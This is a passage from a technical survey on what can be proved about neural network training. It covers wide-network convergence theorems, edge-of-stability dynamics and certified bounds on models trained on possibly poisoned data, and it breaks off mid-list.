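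Closing this gap would require a bound on curvature. Suppose M is a proven upper limit on how sharply the output curves as the example weights change, for every choice of weights between the full data and the reduced data. Then the straight-line prediction is wrong by at most ½·M·k after k deletions. Ilyas and Engstrom assume smoothness but do not put a number on M.

Testing the curvature only near the full data would not give that number. In the one-parameter network, the derivative of w with respect to the weight of b is −0.16 when b has its full weight and −4 when that weight reaches zero. The metagradient measures only the first value, and the second is 25 times as large in magnitude. The methods in "Bounding every model that altered data could produce" enclose all the parameters that each step could reach instead of extrapolating from a single run.

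## What is proved about gradient descent over a whole run

In most networks the neural tangent kernel changes during a run, so one cannot simply repeat the formula for a single training step. In very wide networks, which have a huge number of units per layer, the kernel hardly changes, and researchers have used this to prove that gradient descent brings the training loss to zero. These convergence theorems are the closest existing results to a guarantee that training will succeed.

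### Why width helps

For a training set of n examples, collect the errors f(x; θ) − y in a list e, and let K be the n-by-n table of kernel values between the examples. A training step on the average squared loss changes the errors to approximately

e(t+1) ≈ e(t) − (η/n)·K·e(t)

If K stays fixed, the errors split into n independent parts, one for each eigenvalue λ of K, and every step multiplies the part belonging to λ by 1 − ηλ/n. If η is small enough and the smallest eigenvalue is positive, all the errors shrink towards zero.

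The one-parameter network does not meet this condition. For the inputs 1 and 2, K has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) and eigenvalues 5 and 0. With η = 0.2, one part of the error halves at every step and the other never changes. The unchanging part leaves errors of −0.4 and 0.2 at w = 0.6. Adding an offset, so that f(x) = wx + c, adds 1 to every kernel value and changes the eigenvalues to about 6.85 and 0.15. The slower part of the error now shrinks by about 1.5% per step, and both answers converge to 1.

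The kernel is exactly constant in these two examples because the output is linear in the parameters. In a wide nonlinear network, the kernel is nearly constant because so many units contribute to the output that each unit's parameters need to change only slightly to correct it.

*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) makes this argument precise for a network with one hidden layer of m relu units. The network multiplies each unit's output by a fixed sign, +1 or −1, adds the results and divides by √m. Training adjusts only the weights into the hidden units, which start at random Gaussian values, and uses the sum of the squared errors instead of the average. The theorem assumes that every input has length 1, that the desired outputs are bounded and that no input is a multiple of another. The last assumption ensures that λ₀,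 the smallest eigenvalue of K in an infinitely wide network, is positive. If m is large enough and η small enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights, the squared error after t steps is at most (1 − ηλ₀/2)ᵗ times its initial value.

The proof has four steps:

1. At the start, K is an average over m random units, so in a wide network it is close to its infinite-width value. Its smallest eigenvalue is then at least ¾λ₀ with high probability.
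2. The kernel between two examples depends on how many units are active on both, so it changes only when a unit switches on or off for some example. If no unit moves further than a small distance R, of order δλ₀/n², few units can switch, and the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2.
3. As long as it stays above λ₀/2, the errors shrink by a fixed factor per step. The gradients shrink with them, so each unit travels only a limited total distance, at most of order √n·‖e(0)‖/(√m·λ₀). This distance gets smaller as the network gets wider.
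4. If m is large enough, the distance is less than R. The units therefore never move far enough to change the kernel much, and the errors keep shrinking.

The argument works by induction. If the errors have shrunk on schedule up to step t, every unit's weights are still within R of their starting values, so the errors also shrink on schedule at the next step.

### How wide the network has to be

The number of hidden units, m, must be of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) for the distance in the proof to be less than R. With n = 1,000 examples, the factor n⁶ is already 10¹⁸. Dividing by λ₀⁴ multiplies this by at least 16, because λ₀ cannot exceed ½, and allowing a failure probability δ of 1% multiplies it by another million. The learning rate must also be small, of order λ₀/n². If the unstated constant is 1, the guaranteed reduction in squared error is at most about one part in eight million per step.

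Real networks of modest width fit their training data much faster than this. Du and colleagues also trained networks of several widths on 1,000 random inputs with random labels. As the theory predicts, the wider networks converged faster, their weights changed less, and fewer of their units switched on or off.

Later proofs reduced the required width. Because their assumptions differ, *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks* (Razborov, 2022) translates several of them into one setting, a two-layer ReLU network with random inputs of dimension d. These include the proofs in *Quadratic Suffices for Over-parametrization via Matrix Chernoff Bound* (2019) and *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019). Razborov also adds a further improvement. The table below omits constants and logarithmic factors, so its numbers give only the rough scale.

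| Result | Required width | With n = 1,000 and d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | n⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| *Quadratic Suffices for Over-parametrization via Matrix Chernoff Bound* | n⁴/d² | 10⁸ |
| *Towards moderate overparameterization* | n⁴/d³ | 10⁶ |
| Razborov | The larger of n and n⁴/d⁴ | 10⁴ |
| Least width that could fit arbitrary labels | n/d | 10 |

The last row is a limit on what any training method could achieve. Razborov's experiments on synthetic data suggest that gradient descent may succeed almost down to this limit, so much of the remaining gap probably comes from the proofs rather than the networks.

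In *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*, Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021) trained both layers and needed only about n^1.5 parameters, but their proof requires a smooth function in place of relu. For deep relu networks with L layers, they list earlier requirements of n⁸L¹² and n²⁴L¹² parameters, which are too large to be useful in most cases of interest. In *Improved Overparametrization Bounds for Global Convergence of SGD for Shallow Neural Networks*, Polaczyk and Cyranka (2022) lowered the width needed for stochastic gradient descent, which trains on batches. Classification can be easier, since two-layer relu networks with the logistic loss need a width that grows only as a power of log n, according to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025). However, Song and colleagues point out that this result uses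 a weaker notion of convergence.

### Theorems that allow the network to learn features

A network whose kernel stays fixed is effectively a linear model. Its output is the starting output plus a weighted sum of the entries of ∇f(x; θ(0)). These entries are the model's *features*, the properties of the input that it can use, and they depend only on the random starting parameters. Training changes the weights on these features but does not create new ones. Many researchers believe that networks work well because they learn features suited to the data, and some therefore dismiss the fixed-kernel theorems as irrelevant to practice. Razborov considers this criticism partly fair but defends the simple case as a place to develop the mathematics.

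Shi, Wei and Liang (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning*, analysed two-layer relu networks that do learn features. Training adjusts both layers and draws a fresh sample of data at every step, so the result concerns the expected loss on the whole data distribution. At the start, the gradient for a hidden unit with weights w and threshold b is approximately proportional to

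G(w, b) = the average of y·x, counting only inputs with w·x > b

Suppose the inputs form two tight clusters, one around μ with label 1 and one around −μ with label −1, and let b be 0. G is μ/2 for a unit active on the first cluster, and also for a unit active on the second, because the label and the input both change sign. The first training step therefore moves every unit along the line through the two cluster centres, whatever its random starting direction. Under a fixed-kernel analysis, the units would barely move.

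Shi and colleagues call a direction a gradient feature if, for enough random units, the vector G is sufficiently large and points close to that direction. They prove that training reaches a loss competitive with that of the best network built from these features. The required width grows as 1/ε⁴ for an error tolerance ε, so halving the tolerance requires 16 times as many units.

The theorem assumes little about the data beyond bounded inputs and labels, but it is useful only if some network built from gradient features has a low loss. Shi and colleagues show that such a network exists for several kinds of structured data, including mixtures of Gaussian clusters, linear data, labels that depend on only a few directions in the input, and parity functions, whose label depends on whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are on.

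More recent theorems also restrict either the data or the conclusion. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) concerns orthogonally separable data, in which inputs with the same label lie less than 90 degrees apart and inputs with different labels at least 90 degrees apart. In *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026) study the *mean-field* limit, in which the network is infinitely wide but its units still move substantially. Their result covers attention layers, which language models use to relate the words of a text to one another. They prove that if training converges, it converges to a global minimum of the loss, but not that it converges.

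*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) requires only one wide block near the output and allows the parameters to move far from their starting values. The theorem guarantees that training comes close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. A separate result shows that stationary points outside an exceptional set are global minima, but the training theorem does not rule out that training ends near that set.

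*Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) gives the most general result. Its theorem covers feedforward networks of any width and depth, with any starting parameters and any dataset. It guarantees that the smallest squared gradient in T steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^(1/L), where L is the number of layers. With ten layers, reducing this bound tenfold takes ten billion times as many steps.

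A small gradient also does not imply a low loss. The network f(x) = u·v·x has zero gradient at u = v = 0, where it outputs 0 for every input. Its average loss on the two examples a and b is 0.5 at that point, ten times the minimum.

### The edge of stability

The proof by Du and colleagues requires a learning rate of order λ₀/n², and the one by Mu and Klabjan requires a rate that is small relative to the size of the parameters. Developers use much larger rates because small ones make training slow, and the usual proofs do not apply at the larger rates.

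The classical guarantee for gradient descent requires the curvature of the loss to stay below 2/η. In the one-parameter network the curvature is 2.5, and each step multiplies the distance from w to the minimum at 0.6 by 1 − 2.5η. With η = 0.8 this factor is −1, so a run from w = 0 jumps between 0 and 1.2 forever. With η above 0.8, each jump is larger than the last, and training diverges. With many parameters, the relevant curvature is the *sharpness*, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

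Training can succeed even when the sharpness does not stay below 2/η. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness during full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from all the training data. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value, a regime they named the edge of stability. The loss went up and down over short periods but fell over long ones.

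In one experiment they trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 small photographs with η = 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. After the sharpness crossed 200, the parameters oscillated more and more widely, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. The loss then continued to fall instead of diverging. In a similar run, lowering η from 2/200 to 2/300 made the sharpness immediately start rising again.

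A small enough η avoids the problem but may be impractical. When Cohen and colleagues trained a standard image network with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so staying below the threshold throughout would require η below about 0.0009. They did not know why the sharpness rises. It rises less in wider networks, which is consistent with the fixed-kernel theory. With small batches, the learning rate and batch size strongly influence the sharpness, but it does not settle at a particular value.

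A run on the network f(x) = u·v·x can start near an unstable minimum without diverging. The network's loss on a and b is lowest wherever u·v = 0.6, and the curvature at such a minimum is 2.5(u² + v²). With tiny steps, a run that starts at u = 1.35 and v = 0.45, where u·v is 0.6075, would end at a minimum with curvature of about 5. With η = 0.5, minima with curvature above 4 are unstable, so u·v swings around 0.6 by growing amounts, reaching 0.92 at step 10 and 0.17 at step 11. The swings then shrink, and the run settles at a different minimum, with curvature of about 3.4.

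The swings cause this change. Each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²(2.5uv − 1.5)², so large swings bring u² and v² closer together. Minima where u² and v² are closer have lower curvature.

Alex Damian and colleagues showed in 2023 that a similar mechanism operates more generally. When the parameters oscillate by a distance x along the direction of greatest curvature, the gradient contains an extra term, ½x²·∇S, where S is the sharpness. Subtracting this term reduces the sharpness, and larger oscillations reduce it more.

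### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, set aside the individual oscillations and modelled the average path through them. When one direction is at the edge of stability, their central flow is

dθ/dt = −η·[∇L(θ) + ½σ²·∇S(θ)]

Here σ² stands for the average squared size of the oscillations. To find it, Cohen and colleagues require the sharpness to stay at exactly 2/η, which gives

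σ² = −2·(∇S·∇L)/‖∇S‖²

The formula applies while the loss gradient would otherwise increase the sharpness. The path follows the gradient but leaves out the component that would cause this increase. A more general version handles oscillation in several directions at once. The paper also derives flows for RMSProp, a method that adapts the step size for each parameter.

The flow's predictions are unusually specific for a theory of training. For a vision transformer, a type of image network, the flow predicted the average size of the oscillations and stayed close to the actual parameters, while ordinary gradient flow, which follows −∇L in infinitely small steps, drifted away from them. The flow also predicted smoothed loss curves for several other architectures. The loss along the flow always falls, even when the actual loss temporarily rises, so it measures progress more clearly.

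Cohen and colleagues' derivation is not a proof, however. It assumes, based on experiments, that the sharpness stays near 2/η. They treat only full-batch training and do not prove a bound on the distance between the flow and the actual run. They note that even for stable training, existing bounds on the distance between gradient descent and gradient flow grow exponentially with time, far faster than the observed distance.

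In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) looked for conditions under which the central flow is the exact limit of gradient descent. He considers a loss of the form g + εh, where g forms a steep valley and the small term εh pulls the parameters slowly along its floor. The parameters oscillate from one step to the next, the sharpness fluctuates over about 1/√ε steps, and the movement along the valley takes about 1/ε steps. As ε goes to zero, the path approaches the central flow. Berthier describes his results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence, because his method does not bound the terms it leaves out. He must also assume that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η, and notes that artificial examples can violate this.

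Rigorous results exist for narrower cases. Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent with one unstable direction follows a path constrained to the stable region. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues analysed a simple function built to show the same behaviour, and explained why training on it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η.

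In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) derived central flows for momentum methods, including the widely used optimiser Adam, and confirmed in experiments that they track training. *Edge Flow* (2026) models the oscillations in more detail. It also reproduces how the sharpness first overshoots 2/η and then settles, which the central flow averages away.

Relu networks are particularly hard to analyze because the second derivatives jump whenever a unit switches on or off. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (2026) examines how the central flow changes quantities that gradient flow would conserve. The analysis assumes that no unit switches during an oscillation, but in a network with three hidden units, this failed in fewer than ten steps.

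### Low loss does not determine the model

A convergence theorem guarantees only a low training loss, even when all its assumptions hold, and many different models can have the same low loss. Du and colleagues note that training only the first layer of their network and training only its output layer can both reach zero loss but learn different functions. Their theorem also holds when the labels are random numbers, in which case the network fits its data perfectly without learning anything true about new inputs. The section "What success on the training data says about other inputs" covers the additional assumptions needed to draw conclusions about new data.

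The starting weights can determine whether a trained network meets a specification. For example, if the network f(x) = wx + c is trained only on the input 1 with target 1, the loss is zero whenever w + c = 1. Gradient descent from w = c = 0 converges to w = c = 0.5, giving f(2) = 1.5. From w = 1 and c = 0, the loss is already zero, so training changes nothing and f(2) = 2. Only the first model satisfies a specification that requires f(2) ≤ 1.6.

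## Bounding every model that altered data could produce

The reachable parameter set contains every setting of the parameters that training could produce if the data varied within stated limits. Finding this set exactly would usually require training on every permitted dataset. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to delete 10 examples out of 1,000, and if a label can take any value in a range, there are infinitely many datasets.

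An every-outcome guarantee needs only an over-approximation of this set. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes one by tracking a set of possible parameter values through the training run instead of a single value for each parameter. A developer can then check many specifications against the final set without recomputing it. Similar sets help bound the error on new data ("What success on the training data says about other inputs") and find safe regions for later updates ("Keeping a guarantee through later updates").

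### Training with intervals

In its simplest form, Abstract Gradient Training keeps a lower and an upper bound for every parameter. Before the first step, both equal the parameter's starting value. Each training step then has four parts:

1. For every example in the batch, compute an interval for each quantity in the forward pass, from the input to the output.
2. Work backwards through the layers to find an interval for each entry of that example's gradient.
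3. Combine these into an interval [g, h] for each entry of the average gradient, allowing for the permitted changes to the data.
4. Replace each parameter's interval [l, u] with [l − η·h, u − η·g].

The forward pass uses interval bound propagation, but the weights are now intervals as well. If a layer's weights have midpoints M and half-widths R, and its inputs have midpoints m and half-widths r, the products have half-widths of at most

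(|M| + R)·r + R·|m|

With R = 0, this is the formula for a finished network. Because of the terms with R, even an exactly known input gives an uncertain output.

The backward pass starts from the derivative of the loss. For the squared loss ½(f − y)², this is the output minus the label, so intervals for the output and label give an interval for the derivative. At a ReLU, the derivative is 1 if the incoming interval is entirely positive, 0 if it is entirely negative, and anywhere in [0, 1] if the interval contains both signs.

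The one-parameter network f(x) = w·x shows the first step. Suppose the label y of the example a could lie anywhere in [0.5, 1.5], while the example b is known exactly. At w = 0, the gradient on a is −y, which lies in [−1.5, −0.5], and the gradient on b is −2. Their average lies in [−1.75, −1.25], so with η = 0.2 the new w lies in [0.25, 0.35]. This interval is exact because the labels 0.5 and 1.5 produce its endpoints.

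After the last training step, a forward pass with the final intervals bounds the score of each class for a given input. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted change to the data could have altered the prediction. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs for which the prediction is correct and the method proves that no permitted change could have altered it. It can be low because changes to the data really could have altered many predictions or because the intervals are loose, and it is not possible to tell which from the certified accuracy alone.

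Interval operations take at most about four times as much computation as ordinary ones, but Sosnin and colleagues found that computing the bounds typically less than doubled the training time. They also adapted CROWN, a more precise method that bounds a network's output by linear functions of its input, to the forward pass. They kept plain intervals for the backward pass because linear bounds on the softmax function can be far looser than the range from 0 to 1 that every probability lies in.

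### Removed, replaced and slightly changed examples

The third part of the step depends on how the data could have been altered. Suppose up to n of the B examples in a batch could be missing. The average of any one gradient entry is highest when the n examples with the smallest values are missing, so its upper bound is the average of the B − n largest upper bounds. Similarly, its lower bound is the average of the B − n smallest lower bounds. Removing fewer than n examples cannot give a more extreme average.

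In the one-parameter network at w = 0, the gradients are −1 on a and −2 on b. If either example could be missing, the average gradient lies in [−2, −1] and the next w lies in [0.2, 0.4]. Training only on a gives 0.2 and training only on b gives 0.4, so these bounds are exact too.

Replacement is harder because the new example could be anything. An example with input 1 and label 1,000 has a gradient of −1,000 at w = 0. Putting it in place of a would move w to 100.2 in a single step, and a larger label would move it further, so no finite interval covers every case. The remedy is *gradient clipping*. Training cuts each entry of each example's gradient to the range [−κ, κ], where κ is a limit chosen by the developer. The n replaced examples can then contribute at most n·κ to the sum, whatever they contain, and the upper bound on the average becomes

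(sum of the B − n largest upper bounds + n·κ) / B

With κ = 2 and one of the two examples replaced, the average lies in [−2, 0.5] and w in [−0.1, 0.4] after one step. The guarantee covers only training with clipping, so the developer has to clip the gradients in the real run too, which can make the model less accurate. Private training methods clip gradients for a similar reason, though they usually limit the length of the whole gradient instead of each entry ("Training so that no single example can matter much").

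For slight changes, the limits apply to how far an input or a label may move. The algorithm computes two gradient intervals for each example, one with the original data and one that allows the change. The gap between their upper bounds is the most that altering the example can add to the sum. The algorithm adds the n largest gaps to the sum of the original upper bounds, then divides by B to get the upper bound on the average. If one of the two labels in the small network could be wrong by up to 0.5, altering a would change the sum at w = 0 by up to 0.5, and altering b would change it by up to 1. The algorithm uses the larger change, so the average again lies in [−2, −1].

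With more than one parameter, these rules become loose. The algorithm picks the n worst examples separately for each parameter, but a real attacker must alter the same n examples for all of them. It also picks again at every step, as if the attacker could alter n examples in each batch. The guarantee for the whole dataset still covers only n alterations in total, because all of them might fall in the same batch. Sosnin and colleagues note that a statistical argument supports a less conservative guarantee that holds only with high probability, if the attacker cannot control the order of the data and the alterations are spread evenly over the batches.

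### What has to stay the same

The bounds hold for one set of starting parameters, one order of the data and one set of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps. Reordering a and b changed the result of a short run from 0.44 to 0.52, and bounds computed for the first order might not contain the second result. In principle, one can relax these conditions, for instance by starting from intervals instead of exact values, but Sosnin and colleagues warn that this takes more computation and loosens the bounds.

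The fixed order of examples matters when contributors withdraw data. In the calculation, removing an example shrinks its batch and leaves every other example in its original batch. A program that refilled the batches after a deletion would move later examples into different steps, so its final parameters could lie outside the computed set.

If retraining uses the same batches, removal bounds could help a service that must honour deletion requests. Such a service normally has to take its model offline and retrain it. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that it could delay retraining as long as no more than n contributors have asked to withdraw an example. In the meantime, it could still answer any query whose prediction is certified to be stable under n removals, because retraining would not change that prediction.

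The conditions restrict only what the attacker can change, so the guarantee holds even against someone who has seen the network, the data, the random seed and every intermediate value of the parameters.

### Why the intervals keep growing

The first step of the small example gave an exact interval, but the second does not. With w in [0.25, 0.35], the gradient on a lies in [−1.25, −0.15] and the gradient on b in [−1, −0.6], so the average lies in [−1.125, −0.375]. The update gives

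[0.25 + 0.2·0.375, 0.35 + 0.2·1.125] = [0.325, 0.575]

The true range is [0.375, 0.525]. The algorithm reaches 0.575 by combining w = 0.35 with a gradient of −1.125, but that gradient occurs only at w = 0.25. In real runs, a higher w has a higher gradient and therefore rises less, so differences between runs shrink. The interval update treats w and its gradient as independent, so its bounds don't reflect this shrinkage.

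| Steps | True range of w | Interval algorithm | True width | Computed width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.25, 0.35] | [0.25, 0.35] | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | [0.375, 0.525] | [0.325, 0.575] | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 | [0.4375, 0.6125] | [0.2875, 0.7625] | 0.175 | 0.475 |
| 10 | [0.50, 0.70] | [−5.07, 6.27] | 0.20 | 11.33 |

A real training step halves the existing width and adds 0.1 for the uncertain label, so the true width after t steps is 0.2·(1 − 0.5ᵗ), which tends to 0.2. The interval step multiplies the existing width by 1.5 before adding 0.1, so the computed width is 0.2·(1.5ᵗ − 1), which grows without limit. If the specification requires the answer at x = 1 to be at most 0.7, every reachable model satisfies it at every step, but the algorithm can prove this only for the first two steps.

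The same thing happens in any network. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024), which describes a related interval method, points out that subtracting one interval from another always adds their widths. The parameter intervals can therefore never shrink, even while the training runs they describe are converging. *FullCert* also examines the standard convergence proof for convex losses, which relies on each step moving the parameters towards the optimum. With intervals, this argument fails once the parameter interval overlaps the possible optima, because some parameters in it may be on the wrong side.

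They conclude that a certified run should take few steps, and small ones. These recommendations conflict, because training needs more steps when each is smaller. In the one-parameter network, taking fewer steps is better. With η = 0.4, a single step takes w straight to its minimum for any label of a, and the computed interval is exactly [0.5, 0.7]. Halving the distance to the minimum takes one step at η = 0.2, which multiplies any existing width by 1.5, but 14 steps at η = 0.02, which roughly double it.

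FullCert's experiments give weak support to the same conclusion. With small networks on a simple classification task, certified accuracy was 71% at a learning rate of 0.01 and 75% at 1.0. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that the intervals had less time to widen because training was faster.

### How much interval bounds have certified

FullCert assumes an unusually powerful attacker, who can move every input feature of every training example by up to ε and can also alter the test input. Lorenz and colleagues tested it on three-layer networks with two datasets. Two-Moons has 1,000 training points in the plane, arranged in two interleaved half circles, and the other dataset has 9,831 images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7. When training started from random parameters, certified accuracy reached 75% on Two-Moons with ε = 0.001 and 60% on the digits with ε = 0.0001. Guessing would be right about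 half the time on either task, so 60% is weak, especially for digits as easy to tell apart as 1 and 7.

First training the network on 100 examples assumed to be clean raised certified accuracy, because less of the training then used intervals. Certified accuracy fell as ε increased. For two-layer networks on Two-Moons, it averaged 83.9% at ε = 0.0001 and 36.7% at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.1, the results also varied greatly with the random starting parameters.

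Abstract Gradient Training can limit the attacker to n examples per batch, which allows stronger changes to each. Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units to predict household electricity use, making one pass through about two million records in batches of 10,000. The bounds on the average error remained informative even when every example in a batch could change slightly. The bounds were looser for wider and deeper networks and tighter for larger batches, because the same number of altered examples made up a smaller share of a larger batch.

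The comparison on handwritten digits is less favourable to Abstract Gradient Training. The test used a linear classifier trained for only three steps on images reduced to 32 numbers each. Every step used all 60,000 images, and the attacker could flip labels. Abstract Gradient Training computed its bounds in a few seconds. Deep Partition Aggregation, an earlier method that trains thousands of models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, took about 20 hours with 3,000 models, but it gave stronger guarantees at every number of flipped labels tested. A developer who has enough computing time for an ensemble may therefore prefer one, but Abstract Gradient Training has the advantage of certifying a single model.

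Keeping most parameters fixed avoids most of the growth in the larger image networks. In one experiment, Sosnin and colleagues first trained a small convolutional network on trusted retinal scans to separate normal from abnormal ones. They then added scans of a rarer disease, which an attacker might have altered, and trained only the last dense layer for two epochs. Half of the 6,000 scans in each batch showed the new disease.

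A sensible minimum for the certified accuracy is the model's accuracy before this extra training, because below that the developer would have a better guarantee without the new data. The certified accuracy fell to this level when the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, or 20% of the new examples. It also fell to this level when the attacker could instead alter about 500 images by slightly more than 0.02.

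Guarantees against backdoors were much weaker, because the attacker can also add a trigger to the test image. Even with unaltered training data, allowing changes of 0.009 to test images reduced certified accuracy to below 50%. Tighter bounds on the training run would not solve this part of the problem, which concerns the finished model.

Another experiment used a network that predicts a car's steering angle from camera images. The researchers trained its dense layers on data from a drive in difficult light, for two epochs with batches of 10,000. The certified error grew with the number of labels that could be wrong and was very sensitive to how much each label could change.

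Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that meaningful guarantees often require large batches or few epochs. They also found the bounds much looser for classification into many classes than for regression or two-class problems. Part of the reason is the softmax function. If ten classes each have a score somewhere in [−1, 1], the interval for each probability runs from about 1.5% to 45%. Any one class can reach 45%, but all ten cannot at once, because the probabilities add up to 1. The intervals do not include this constraint, and the backward pass spreads the resulting uncertainty through the whole network.

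### Solving each step exactly

Much of the growth comes from bounding the parts of a training step one after another. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) avoids this by treating the whole step as one optimisation problem. It expresses the forward pass, the loss, the backward pass and the parameter update as constraints. A solver then finds the lowest and highest values each updated parameter can take.

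The problem is *bilinear* because the weights and the activations are both unknown and the network multiplies them. It is *mixed-integer* because each ReLU is either on or off, which the constraints represent with a variable that must be 0 or 1. Each training step requires 2m such optimisations for a network with m parameters. Only the resulting intervals carry over to the next step.

In the one-parameter network, the solver uses the complete update, w → 0.5w + 0.1y + 0.2. For w in [0.25, 0.35] and y in [0.5, 1.5], the result lies in [0.375, 0.525], the true range. At every step, the computed width now halves and then grows by 0.1 because of the uncertainty in the label, so it tends to 0.2, the correct limit.

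Lorenz and colleagues compared MIBP-Cert with FullCert on small datasets, including Iris (measurements of flowers) and a breast cancer dataset (measurements of tumours). The attacker could again change every training input by up to ε.

| Dataset | ε | Certified accuracy, FullCert | Certified accuracy, MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Moons | 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Two-Moons | 0.01 | 71.5% | 81.4% |
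| Iris, two classes | 0.2 | 76% | 92% |
| Iris, two classes | 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| Breast cancer | 0.001 | 83% | 94% |
| Breast cancer | 0.01 | 38% | 51% |

On Two-Moons, the methods do equally well when the data can change only slightly, because the intervals accumulate little width. The exact steps help when the data can change more. MIBP-Cert's results on Two-Moons also varied much less between random seeds.

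The constraints can also describe realistic errors, not just a maximum distance. Lorenz and colleagues used a health survey of 714 adults over 50, in which some people had left questions about mental health unanswered. They proved that 98.6% of the test predictions would stay the same whatever valid answers replaced the missing ones. When they then assumed that people might have overstated their mental health by one level, they could still prove this for 91.5% of the predictions. However, the model was right for only 56.3% of the test cases even if all the data was accurate, so many of these stable predictions were wrong.

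The computation grows quickly with batch size and ε. The solver uses *branch and bound*, which repeatedly splits a problem into cases, such as a relu being on or off, and discards cases that cannot contain the best answer. For the first two training steps with a batch of 10, it explored 4 branches at ε = 0.01 and 36 at ε = 0.1. With a batch of 100, it explored 116 and 174,552 branches, respectively. In the worst case, the number of branches is exponential in the batch size multiplied by the number of relus and classes.

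The authors argue that exact steps also keep training stable, and they saw no diverging bounds in their experiments. But their argument assumes a convex loss, so it does not prove stability for neural networks.

The intervals passed between steps also discard some information. The altered dataset has to be the same throughout the run, but the solver may choose a different one at each step. In the one-parameter network this makes no difference at η = 0.2, because a high label raises w at every step. At η = 0.6, w overshoots the minimum, and the update becomes

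w → −0.5w + 0.3y + 0.6

After one step, w lies in [0.75, 1.05]. After two steps, its true range is [0.375, 0.525], but solving the second step on its own gives [0.225, 0.675]. Reaching 0.225 would require a label of 0.7 in the first step and 0.5 in the second, but the label is the same in both. As training continues, the width of the computed range approaches 0.6, three times the true width.

### Encoding the whole run

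This last source of looseness disappears if the constraints cover all the training steps at once, with a single copy of the altered data. Sosnin and colleagues measured its effect on 128 points like those in Two-Moons. They trained a linear classifier with 10 parameters for 14 steps and allowed the attacker to flip one label. The table gives the total width of the 10 parameter intervals by the number of steps the solver considered together.

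| Steps solved together | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None (interval arithmetic) | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| 1 | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 79.0 | 15 hours |
| 5 | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| 7 | 65.1 | 19 hours |
| All 14 | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Solving single steps exactly removed less than half of the width. In this example, most of the looseness came from information that the intervals between steps left out, such as the fact that the attacker can flip only one label in the whole run. The intermediate cases took longest because the solver had to bound all the parameters again after each group of steps. Each optimisation had a one-hour time limit, after which the solver returned a looser but still valid bound. This is probably why groups of seven steps did worse than groups of five.

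Replacing the products and the on-or-off choices with linear inequalities that contain them reduces the computation. Solving this linear version for all 14 steps together took under three minutes but gave a width of 207.7, slightly worse than solving single steps exactly.

The researchers checked the 14-step bounds by retraining the classifier with each of the 128 labels flipped in turn. Every bound was exact, meaning that some flip produced it. For a single flip, retraining finds these bounds without a solver. But there are about 75 million ways to flip five of 100 labels, and if inputs can vary continuously, trying every case is impossible.

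Even exact parameter intervals can fail to certify a prediction, because they allow combinations in which every parameter takes its worst value at once. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the choice of altered examples, every training step and the final model's predictions on the test inputs into one program. The solver looks for the altered data that causes the most test errors. This makes the method sound and complete for the chosen starting parameters, data order and settings, provided the solver finishes.

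The constraints have to reproduce each relu exactly. If a relu's input u lies in [L, U], with L negative and U positive, and s is a variable that must be 0 or 1, its output z satisfies

z ≥ u, z ≥ 0, z ≤ u − L·(1 − s) and z ≤ U·s

These constraints force z to equal u when s = 1 and 0 when s = 0. The values L and U can come from interval bound propagation. Any valid bounds give the right answer, but loose ones slow the solver down because it has to examine more cases.

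During the search, the solver tracks the damage done by the worst attack found so far and a proven upper limit on the damage that any permitted attack could do. The attack is an altered dataset, so anyone can train on it to confirm the result. If the two numbers are equal, the attack is optimal and the guarantee is exact. If time runs out first, the limit is still a sound guarantee, and the gap between the numbers shows how loose it could be. Interval methods produce only a limit, so a user cannot tell whether a proof failed because a real attack exists or because the limit is loose.

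Sosnin and colleagues narrow the gap by improving both numbers. To strengthen the attacks, they swap a few of the altered examples for others and retrain many candidate models in parallel on a graphics processor. To tighten the limits, they take extra time to find better bounds on the scores of the test inputs. They also calculate the gradients of the original examples separately when the attacker can replace examples entirely, so that only the replacements have loose bounds.

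All of their models had a single linear layer, and each solver run had a limit of one hour:

- On Iris, with 80 training examples, the attacker could replace eight examples with arbitrary ones. Training lasted four epochs in batches of 20. The improvements above greatly shortened the time needed to prove the worst attack optimal.
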